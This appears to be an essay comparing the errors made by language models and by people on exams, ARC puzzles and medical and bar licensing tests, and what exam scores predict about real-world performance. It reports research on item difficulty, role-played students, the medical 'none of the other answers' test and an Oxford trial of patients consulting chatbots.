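A physics student might make the same mistake as a model that says speed halves every second and then wrongly halves the kinetic energy too. GPT-4o made a stranger mistake when it suggested "Old" to complete a five-syllable line of a haiku. Examples of both kinds are easy to find, so several research groups have compared large numbers of answers from models and people.

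Studies have compared which questions people and models fail, which wrong answers they give, and which rules they follow to reach those answers. Candidates can fail the same question but give different wrong answers, or give the same wrong answer by following different rules. In the subtraction 306 − 138, for example, two different bugs led children to write 78, while a third led them to write 232. The keystone argument is about rules, which are the hardest of the three to observe, but most of the evidence is about which questions candidates fail.

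### Which questions are hard?

An examiner who knows which questions people find hard can ask a few hard ones instead of many easy ones, as in Doignon and Falmagne's algebra example. This works only if the order of difficulty is roughly the same for the candidate as for other people.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models four exams for which they also had results from real students. To estimate how hard each question was for the models, they treated the 21 models as a class of students and fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool of exam boards:

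P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

θ is the candidate's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The paper then compares the question difficulties for models with those for students using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation with students' difficulty | Students' hardest third: solved by over 90% of models | Students' easiest third: failed by most models |
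|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low partly because the models did so well. For 76 per cent of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly, so those questions differed little in difficulty for the models. The last column counts the questions that students found easy but more than half of the models missed. There were only a handful, so almost nothing on these exams was easy for people and hard for models in general. An individual model could still have missed other questions that students found easy.

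Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared models with students in a way that works even when the models are nearly always right. They used the probability a model gives each option before it answers a multiple-choice question, which can still vary from question to question when the model always picks the right letter. They collected these probabilities from 18 open-weight models on 1,053 questions about English reading, US history and economics. They asked each question four times with the options in different positions, because the order affects the answer. Large models put almost all the probability on one option, so the researchers also spread it out to match the students' answers as closely as possible. They tuned this step on the same questions they used for the comparison, so their results are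 a best case.

Models matched people most closely on English reading questions for intermediate learners, where the correlation between a model's probability for the right answer and the share of people who got it right ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Most other correlations were weaker. On some history questions for fourth-graders, several models gave the right answer a higher probability when the question was harder for the children. Säuberli and colleagues found that the 18 models were much more like each other than like people, even though they came from four developers. Some history and economics questions included pictures, which the models received as written descriptions, and this may have contributed to the mismatch with people.

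Researchers have also asked models to rate how hard questions are for students. When Li and colleagues did this, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-5 reached 0.34, and the older GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. With the best prompt for each model, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Every model rated the questions as easier than they were, and the ratings from OpenAI's o3 were about three points too low on a ten-point scale.

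These ratings are weak evidence about the models' own mistakes. A teacher can misjudge what her pupils find hard without sharing their misunderstandings, and even expert judges' ratings agree only moderately with students' results. The models' ratings also had little relation to their own errors. When Li and colleagues compared a question that a model had failed with one it had answered correctly, the model had rated the failed one as harder only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

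### Models that play students

Test makers would like to replace expensive trials on pupils with simulated ones, and their experiments show how closely models can imitate pupils when told to. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) told models to answer 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of US pupils as if they were pupils at one of four skill levels. They mixed the levels in realistic proportions and counted how many simulated pupils solved each question. At best, the simulated success rates had correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 with those of real pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12, respectively.

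They report that models weaker at mathematics generally made better simulated pupils. But Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which solved 93 per cent of the questions when it answered as itself, matched the real difficulties more closely (0.58 to 0.62) than Meta's Llama 3 8B (0.42 to 0.44), which solved 81 per cent.

Li and colleagues had much less success with role play. Telling a model to answer as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their description of the weak student was brief, and the amount of detail seems to matter. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) told each simulated student which of five skills in subtracting fractions it had mastered, such as borrowing from a whole number. They compared the results with those of 536 real pupils on 15 questions. When Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash,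 with its reasoning mode on, simply had to predict a typical student's answers, the rank correlation between its question difficulties and the pupils' was only 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the simulated students had randomly chosen skills, and to 0.90 when they had skills in the same proportions as the real pupils.

Much of that improvement comes from the instructions. A model told that a student can't borrow only needs to recognise which questions require borrowing and get those wrong. So the experiment shows that Gemini can work out how a missing skill would affect a pupil's answers, but not that it makes such mistakes when it isn't imitating a pupil. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, sometimes does. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5, without such instructions, produced question difficulties with a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's. But they also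 report that the match between models and people varies widely from test to test.

### Which wrong answer?

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, studied which wrong answers models choose. They collected 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, so the researchers knew which wrong option was the most popular. They tested ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from very small models to ones with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

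When the models answered by choosing a letter and got the question wrong, they picked the wrong option that students chose most often 49 to 59 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong, compared with 435 for the largest, but it still picked the students' most common wrong answer in 52 per cent of its errors.

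Students who get a question wrong don't always choose the most popular wrong option either, so these figures may be consistent with the claim that models err like students, even if they look low. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a question on which 30 per cent of students choose one wrong option, 20 per cent another and 15 per cent the third. Of the students who get this question wrong, only 46 per cent (30 out of 65) pick the most popular wrong option. If real questions resemble the example, the models chose that option at least as often as a typical student who gets the question wrong. The right comparison would be the actual figure for students, which the paper doesn't give.

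The result also depends on how the researchers obtain an answer from the model. In a second version, they had the model score the text of each option separately, without seeing the others, and took the likeliest text as its answer. The share of errors that matched the students' most common wrong answer dropped to between 39 and 44 per cent. The researchers suggest that the lettered format works better because students also compare the options with one another. The second version also produced many more errors, 1,323 instead of 435 for the largest Qwen model. Some of the extra errors probably come from the scoring, since a wrong answer can be likelier text for reasons unrelated to the question.

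Säuberli and colleagues conclude that models are bad at predicting which wrong options tempt people. They compared the models with an imaginary candidate that spreads its wrong answers evenly over the three distractors. Only a few very large models, on one set of reading questions, came significantly closer to people's answers than this candidate. Liu and colleagues looked only at questions that a model got wrong, while Säuberli and colleagues also included those it got right, where the distractors receive very little probability. Both results can be true if a model that chooses a distractor often chooses the one most popular with students, but also avoids many distractors that students choose.

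If a model made only some of the mistakes students make, the examiner would have no new ones to worry about. But a multiple-choice test can hardly reveal new mistakes. Suppose a question offers four answers to 63 − 29: the correct 34, 46 (always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger), 44 (borrowing without reducing the tens) and 92 (adding). A model with a rule that no child has might get 37. Since 37 isn't listed, the model has to choose another answer. If it chooses 46, it will seem to have made a well-known childhood mistake, and if it chooses 34 because that is closest, it will be marked correct.

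Multiple-choice tests can hide mistakes that only models make, especially when the wrong options are based on human mistakes. In the Force Concept Inventory, every wrong option is a mistake that people make, so any wrong option a model picks is a human mistake. The results can show which human mistakes a model makes more often, but researchers need open-ended questions to find mistakes that no student would make.

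### What rule lies behind the answer?

ARC's grid puzzles, which Beger and colleagues also used, are questions of this kind, because the solver builds the answer grid cell by cell and can go wrong in many ways. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the rules behind thousands of them.

Their method is a modern version of Brown and Burton's work on subtraction bugs. For each puzzle they started with a short program that carries out the correct rule. People had written 400 of these programs, and a language model wrote most of the rest. The researchers then showed a language model the puzzle, the correct program and somebody's wrong grid, and asked it to change up to two, four or eight lines so that the program would produce that wrong grid. They made 15 attempts for each error and kept only the altered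 programs whose output matched the wrong grid, allowing for a cell or two of difference in larger grids.

In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer matches a program that turns the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so people who gave this answer had probably noticed a real pattern and stopped checking too early.

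The human answers came from more than 1,700 people who had attempted the puzzles online. LeGris and colleagues removed near misses, blank grids and plain copies of the puzzle, which left 6,261 different wrong grids. Two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, produced 4,166 wrong grids, counting the same grid again if it came from a different model or setting. GPT-OSS-120B was run at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model writes for itself before it answers.

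| Who solved the puzzles | Right on one attempt | Wrong answers that a program reproduced | Wrong answers from picking the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 52% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25% | 63% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72% | 54% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5 | 81% | 52% | 64% |

The last column counts only errors that a program reproduced. "Picking the wrong feature" means, for example, choosing the rightmost shape instead of the rarest. The figures for people come from a somewhat wider set of puzzles than the figures for the models, so small differences in that column mean little.

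People and models made similar mistakes. The most common error for both was picking the wrong feature. The programs behind the wrong answers were usually shorter than the correct one, even after the researchers allowed for their method's tendency to shorten programs. Many of the wrong rules also fit some of the puzzle's examples but not all. The researchers compare this to satisficing, or settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best.

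To test whether human and model errors could still be told apart, LeGris and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the differences between faulty and correct programs. When the classifiers compared a human error with an error by GPT-OSS at low or medium effort on the same puzzle, they identified which was which 68 to 77 per cent of the time. For the two configurations that solved more puzzles than people do, they were right only 57 to 63 per cent of the time, which isn't reliably better than guessing.

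By this measure, the stronger models make mistakes more like people's. In the last column of the table, however, the weaker settings come closest to the human figure. The stronger models also made fewer errors, so the classifiers had less data. In the 56 puzzles on which everyone made at least one error, programs reproduced 112 different errors by Qwen and 128 by GPT-OSS at high effort, compared with more than 200 at each of the lower settings. The evidence that stronger models make more humanlike mistakes is therefore suggestive, but it rests on few cases.

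The method also makes the errors look more alike. It starts from the correct program and changes a few lines, so it finds only mistakes that are close to the correct rule. It found no such program for about half of the human errors and for 37 to 48 per cent of the models' errors. If people and models differ mainly in their strangest mistakes, the method misses most of the difference. When the researchers tested the whole procedure on 148 errors they had constructed, it assigned the right kind to 65 to 76 per cent of them. A program that reproduces a person's wrong grid also need not be the rule that person followed, as the two children who write 78 show.

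People and models differed much more clearly in which puzzles they failed. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and those of each model configuration was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model configurations. Three of the four configurations are GPT-OSS at different settings, so we would expect some of that agreement. But the correlation between Qwen and GPT-OSS was also at least 0.49 at every setting, higher than either model's correlation with people.

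Unlike in the medical exam, the low correlation can't come only from models that solve almost everything. GPT-OSS at medium effort solved about half of the puzzles, roughly as many as people did, but failed on different ones. Chance variation in the human results will have lowered the correlation figures somewhat. The study also doesn't show how the most capable systems' errors compare with people's, since those systems now solve nearly all of these puzzles.

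People and these models seem to adopt similar kinds of wrong rules, but on different puzzles. This is awkward for the keystone argument, because questions chosen to catch people's mistakes can miss the same kind of mistake when a model makes it on another puzzle. But the agreement among the models suggests that their mistakes have their own pattern. The argument needs mistakes to be few and regular, whether or not people make the same ones.

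### Does a different mistake show a lack of understanding?

Linguists have long distinguished a speaker's competence, which is what she knows of her language, from her performance, which is how well she uses it on a given occasion. Someone who gets lost in a long sentence still knows her language. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in 2020. According to *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), he argued that a score may not reflect competence, because researchers give the task to people and to machines in different ways. He asked for "species-fair" comparisons, in which neither people nor machines face obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

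Comparisons between people and language models can mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. One study found that language models did worse than chance on sentences with nested clauses, whereas people did better. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the people had received instructions and training, but the models had not. When he added a few examples to a model's prompt, it did better than the people had.

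Something similar happened in research on vision. An earlier study had found that people's ability to recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph drops sharply when the patch shrinks slightly, while a machine's accuracy hardly changes. But the study had used the smallest patches that people could still recognise. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with patches chosen for the machine, and the difference disappeared.

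The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias in judging language models. The first, auxiliary oversight, is overlooking an obstacle that stops a model from showing an ability it has. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, is deciding that a model lacks an ability because it doesn't do the task the way people do, like concluding that a pocket calculator can't multiply because it works in binary.

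Some of the ARC results clearly show the first problem. GPT-OSS gave 1,153 wrong answers at high effort, but only 742 contained a valid grid. In the other 411, it ran out of space or produced nothing that the researchers' software could read as a grid, so those failures are little evidence of whether it had found the rule. The same model solved 25 per cent of the puzzles at low effort and 72 per cent at high effort, so failing at low effort is weak evidence that it can't solve a puzzle. People's results depend on conditions too. According to *H-ARC* (2024), which describes the human data, the averages show "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at the given rate of pay.

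Critics can reply that this defence lets people blame the test conditions for any failure and never admit that a model lacks a concept. The defence is convincing only when someone identifies the obstacle and shows that the errors go away without it, as Lampinen did.

GPT-4o's two odd mistakes differ by this standard. Language models process text as chunks, usually words or parts of words, without the sounds, so difficulty counting syllables, rather than a misunderstanding of the form, may explain the haiku mistake. A researcher could test this by writing the syllables out separately. It is much harder to think of an obstacle that would explain the other mistake, in which the model was asked for a line that commits the sunk cost fallacy and wrote one where the speaker refuses to waste more time.

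Critics also have a more basic argument, close to Ryle's. Much of what we mean by understanding a concept like the sunk cost fallacy is being able to recognise and produce ordinary examples of it. If a candidate gives the definition but gets many ordinary cases wrong, whatever the cause, it isn't clear in what sense the candidate understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues go further and point to errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. This step is more doubtful. Such an error is good evidence that a person lacks the concept, because we know how people who have it behave, but we don't know how a model that had it would behave.

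A middle view seems most reasonable, that an unfamiliar mistake doesn't by itself prove a lack of understanding, but repeated failures on ordinary cases count against it until someone finds an obstacle that explains them. If a model contradicts its own earlier answers, that also counts against it, since the comparison assumes nothing about people.

The examiner's inference is in doubt either way, because it relies on knowing how people fail. Millière and Rathkopf warn against using human standards to condemn a model, and their warning applies equally to using those standards to give it credit. If a model can get a haiku wrong for reasons that would never affect a person who understands haikus, it can also pass the exam in ways that a person without that understanding could not.

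## Does passing a professional exam mean the same for a model as for a person?

The haiku teacher rarely finds out whether he judged his student correctly, because nobody checks which poems she later calls haikus. Professional exams are easier to check. Hospitals, for example, record what happens to patients, so researchers can compare a doctor's exam score with her patients' outcomes. Test makers call how well a score predicts later performance its predictive validity.

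If exam scores predict later performance well, an examiner can rely on them without knowing which mistakes candidates make or why. That would be useful with models, since researchers know much less about how they go wrong. But the records behind that prediction come from people, so we have to ask what else those people had in common.

### Doctors' scores and patients' deaths

To practise medicine in the United States, a person has to earn a medical degree and pass the three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). In 2024, Norcini and colleagues matched doctors' scores with the records of 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a patient died in hospital were about 5.5 per cent lower.

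*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data with a method that accounts for patients in one hospital sharing its staff and equipment. The analysis included 150,907 patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or strokes, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. The result was almost the same, with 6 per cent lower odds of death (95 per cent confidence interval, 1 to 11 per cent).

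About 27 in every 1,000 of these patients died in hospital, and 6 per cent lower odds would reduce that to about 25. This would save many lives across a whole health system, but nobody could notice it in one doctor's work. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in patients' risk of dying, compared with 12 per cent for differences between hospitals. A rough calculation from the paper's estimates suggests that exam scores account for only about 2 per cent of the differences between doctors. Where a doctor trained made a bigger difference. Patients of doctors who graduated from medical schools abroad had 17 per cent lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates.

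The study could overstate or understate the link between exam scores and how well doctors perform. Doctors with high scores may work in better-equipped hospitals, and the researchers had no data on staffing or on doctors' years of experience. They also worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which looks after the exam's data and has an interest in showing that the exam works. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critic's podcast, discusses the original paper's faults in response to uncritical praise. But the data leave out everyone who failed to get a licence. If those candidates would have made worse doctors, the true link is stronger than the measured one, as Abulela and colleagues point out.

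A later exam gives similar results. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies specialists in adult medicine, who sit its exam after several years of supervised hospital work. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* describes a study of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors. Patients were 8 per cent less likely to die within seven days of admission if their doctor had scored in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter. By 30 days the difference had shrunk to 3.5 per cent, according to AAHPM's *In Other News*, a newsletter for specialists in palliative care.

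The same researchers found that doctors whom supervisors had rated highly at the end of their training had no fewer patient deaths than doctors with low ratings (the estimate was 2.7 per cent more, with a confidence interval from 5.2 per cent fewer to 11 per cent more). So the exam predicted a difference in deaths that the supervisors' ratings did not. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links low marks in two postgraduate exams with later disciplinary action.

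Professional exams, then, measure more than exam technique. But every doctor in the two American hospital studies had finished medical school and then worked under supervision, so the studies show only how much difference a score makes among doctors with that training. They can't show how patients would fare with someone who had passed the exam but never examined a patient, because no board would license such a person.

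A language model is more like that person than like a newly qualified doctor. Suppose a model scores three standard deviations above the average doctor. If we applied the result of Abulela and colleagues to it, we would expect its patients to have 17 per cent lower odds of dying, since 0.94³ is about 0.83. But this calculation assumes that a high score goes with as much bedside skill in a model as in a doctor.

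### The bar exam

American law comes closer to relying on an exam alone. In Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), David Faigman, a law school dean, and Richard Trachok, who chaired Nevada's board of bar examiners, call law the only profession or trade in the country that requires no training or apprenticeship before practice. They had helped set up a study of whether the state's bar exam predicts how good a lawyer someone becomes.

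All 1,414 lawyers who had recently joined the Nevada bar were invited to take part in the study, and 37 per cent did. Supervisors, colleagues and judges rated them on skills such as analysing problems and writing persuasively. Lawyers who did one standard deviation better on their first attempt at the exam got ratings about 0.2 points higher from judges and 0.1 points higher from supervisors, on a five-point scale. Colleagues' ratings didn't differ. Exam scores alone explained at most 12 per cent of the variation in any group's ratings.

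Faigman and Trachok conclude that the state has been wrong to rely on the exam as its only measure of competence. That may be right, but the ratings were imprecise too. The lawyers chose who would rate them, and most raters were generous, which leaves little variation for any exam to predict. Explaining 12 per cent of the variation means a correlation of about 0.35, which is within the range that Bloom's handbook reported between a knowledge test and case studies.

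In a much smaller study, Foster (2021) gave a practice version of the exam's multiple-choice part to 16 lawyers whose peers regarded them as outstanding. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest did worst. The lawyers had nothing to gain by trying hard, but successful lawyers probably forget much of what the exam tests.

A column on testing in The Bar Examiner, a magazine published by the body that writes much of the bar exam, argues that a licensing exam certifies what candidates can do on the day and doesn't try to predict their careers. But a licence lets someone practise for decades, so the public has to treat it as a prediction of how well they will do the job, whatever the examiners intend. Nevada has changed its system accordingly. Weatherford (2025), in *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*, reports that in May 2025 the state's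 supreme court approved a new licensing exam that also requires aspiring lawyers to work with clients under supervision.

### When the right answer is missing

Models do extremely well on the same exams. OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, and most of the medical licensing questions in the earlier comparison with students were easy for nearly every model. Nobody could repeat the Pennsylvania study on models with scores like these, because it needs candidates whose scores differ. Researchers have instead changed the questions to see whether the models still get them right.

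In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of medical knowledge, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a clinician then reviewed the changed questions, which left 68 in which this was the only correct choice. In PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, Bedi says her team had seen models struggle with complex clinical tasks and suspected the models were relying on pattern matching.

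Suppose a question asks which vitamin a patient with scurvy lacks, and the options are vitamins A, B12, C and D. Someone who knows the answer is vitamin C can still answer correctly if the examiner replaces that option with "none of the other answers", because she can reject the other three. A candidate who only vaguely associates scurvy with vitamin C loses the cue he depended on.

The researchers tried this on six models, listed in PcMed Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* Mancoridis and colleagues also tested all six. According to Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, DeepSeek's model got six of the 68 questions wrong (9 per cent), ChatGPT 18 (26 per cent) and Meta's Llama 26 (38 per cent). These counts may include only the questions each model got wrong because of the change, in which case the models' total error rates were somewhat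 higher.

So part of Llama's and ChatGPT's original scores depended on seeing the right answer among the options. It's harder to say whether this sets them apart from people, because Bedi and colleagues compared models with each other, not with doctors. A student might also be reluctant to choose "none of the other answers", especially if she had never seen it be correct. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, had the best result. Most current models work this way, so the effect may well be smaller now.

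A 2026 study by Rao and colleagues changed the exam format in another way, by making models do the work that comes before a final diagnosis. It gave 21 models 29 standard cases from a medical manual one stage at a time, so that each model had to list possible diagnoses and choose tests before it saw the full picture. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* lists GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4 among the models. According to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time once it had all the relevant information, but the models did consistently badly at the earlier steps.

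An ordinary exam question skips those steps because its writer has already decided which symptoms matter, ordered the tests and left out most of the irrelevant detail. This is unlikely to mislead an examiner about a medical student, who will spend years learning to take a patient's history, but it may mislead an examiner about a model.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

The largest test of exam-passing models with ordinary people is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the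 symptoms.

Each participant had to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model from the company Cohere), or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

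| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when given the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% | 49% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% | 56% |

The participants did much worse than the models had done alone. No group with a chatbot named a relevant condition in more than 34.5 per cent of cases, or chose the right action in more than 44.2 per cent. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

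Some of the models' knowledge was lost during the conversations, and more was lost when participants gave their final answers. The models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the whole scenario, but in about 69 per cent when talking with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Even when the right condition came up, many participants left it out of their final answer. The chatbots mentioned about two conditions per conversation on average, and only a third of these were relevant, so people had to guess which to believe.

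The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also ran a comparison similar to the Pennsylvania study, with models in place of doctors. For each scenario, they collected exam questions on the same topic and compared each model's score with how well participants did when they used that model. The exam score was higher in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, and it was largely unrelated to the participants' results. Simulated patients played by a language model also did better than the participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' own.

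This study is the best evidence that an exam score doesn't predict what happens when the public uses a model, but it has limits. It tested only three models on ten scenarios, so most of the comparison is between scenarios, whereas the American studies compared hundreds or thousands of doctors. The participants were reading about an illness rather than suffering from one, which may have made them worse at describing it. Nobody tested how well a doctor would have done by text message with the same people, and some information would surely have been lost that way too. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one might ask more questions before giving advice, though its exam-style scores wouldn't show whether it does.

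Models have done better in other trials. Bean and colleagues cite one in which doctors who used a language model on diagnostic problems did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists didn't read chest X-rays any better with an AI's help, and the AI alone did better than radiologists with or without its help. Raters have also judged clinical documents written by models to be as good as those written by doctors, or better.

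These results agree with the Oxford study more than they seem to. In all of them, a model does well when given a complete case, but people benefit little from using it. If a hospital could send complete written cases straight to a model, the model's exam score might be a fair guide to its performance. But patients at home can't write up complete cases themselves.

### Why people expect too much

Exam scores are easy to misread, and this matters because people decide where to use a model from a few things they have seen or heard about it. Two groups of economists and computer scientists have studied how people make these decisions.

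In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. After they saw how the model had answered a different question, they gave a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including every subject in MMLU.

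For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's view of how it would do on the other. For example, people who saw a model answer a question about a television comedy didn't change their view of its arithmetic. When people did change their minds, a small language model trained on the survey answers could predict the changes fairly well. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's estimates.

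The researchers then used this small model to estimate how confident people would be in eight real systems, and compared their confidence with what the systems got right. They scored each case as

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the system answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α sets how much a wrong answer matters. Setting α = 99 represents a cautious person who would use a system only when at least 99 per cent sure it is right. If she is 80 per cent confident, the score is 0.8 out of a possible 1 when the system is right and 19.8 out of a possible 99 when it is wrong. Each system's final score is the sum of these scores divided by the highest possible total for that system.

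GPT-4 scored best of the eight systems for someone who needs to be only 50 per cent sure, but worst for the cautious person (α = 99). Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse in the cases people choose to use them for, because people become overconfident. But the scores for the cautious person range only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a small early model, and are based on 500 pairs of questions, so the order may be partly due to chance. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a system on the questions it gets wrong. These scores mean that people were a little over 60 per cent confident on those questions, for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. Dividing each score by the system's own maximum also removes GPT-4's main advantage, that it gets fewer questions wrong.

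The study shows that people are poor at guessing where any of these models will fail, not that they are better off with a weaker model. In one case, Llama 2 kept track of which positions the players in a football team had swapped, and people who saw this became more confident that it could do the same again. The model then failed on an almost identical question.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that this is because people judge a machine as they would judge another person, and assume that what is hard for people is hard for the machine. Exam boards make a similar assumption about people. In the Rasch model described earlier, a right answer to a hard question is strong evidence of ability. Suppose a candidate's ability is either 0 or 2. On a question of difficulty 3, a candidate of ability 2 is almost six times as likely to be right as one of ability 0 (27 per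 cent against 5 per cent). On a question of difficulty −1, she is only 1.3 times as likely (95 per cent against 73 per cent).

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect ChatGPT to struggle with the same questions that people do. They used 414 mathematics questions from an international school test and measured how many adults got each one wrong. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 answered 82 per cent correctly, and it failed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard. But participants expected it to do worse on the questions that people find hard. For each ten-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a question, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about three points, compared with six or seven when predicting another person's. They also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more when it failed an easy question than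 when it failed a hard one.

In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether a person or an AI should answer a question. People were better at easy questions (78 per cent against 66) and the AI at hard ones (66 against 23), so the best strategy was to give the easy questions to the person and the hard ones to the AI. After seeing the results of all their choices, 34 per cent of participants still gave every question to the AI. Only 15 per cent did so in a version that presented the AI as a plain "black box", without a name or the effect of typing out its answers. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but it suggests that part of the problem is how companies present their products.

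People can also underrate a model for the same reason. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting advice chatbot. Some parents saw useless answers that were related to the question, and others saw equally useless answers that no person would have given. Afterwards, 49 per cent of the first group asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of the second, although most of the chatbot's answers were good. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they don't.

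Medical exams are very hard for people, and a person who passes one can normally do easier things, such as asking a patient with a headache whether it came on suddenly. A headline saying that a model has passed may lead readers to assume the same of the model. The models in the Oxford study had the medical knowledge, but they left out easy steps like this in many of their conversations.

### What carries over

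A pass shows that a model can usually find the diagnosis when given a well-written case, often better than a doctor can. Older models did worse when the right answer was removed from the options, so an examiner has reason to check that a score doesn't depend on the format or on the questions having been in the model's training data. But the knowledge is real. Adam Mahdi, who led the Oxford group, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it.

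A medical exam has never been enough on its own to show that a person can be trusted with patients. A board could trust a candidate who passed because it knew that she had also spent years on hospital wards, where senior doctors could stop her mistakes, and because among people with this training, higher scores go with slightly fewer patient deaths. It could also assume that someone who understands meningitis can hold a conversation with a frightened patient. These are facts about medical students, and a model's score gives no reason to believe that they hold for the model.

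## What does a benchmark score show if models' mistakes are unlike ours?

Questions chosen to expose human mistakes may not expose a language model's. But if the tester picks questions at random from a larger set, the model's score still estimates the share of that set it would answer correctly, even if the tester doesn't know what kinds of mistakes it makes.

Suppose a researcher has a collection of 50,000 short poems, draws 100 of them at random and asks a model whether each is a haiku. The model gets 90 right. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range for the share it would get right in the whole collection. If p is the share right in the sample, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the limits are

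(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

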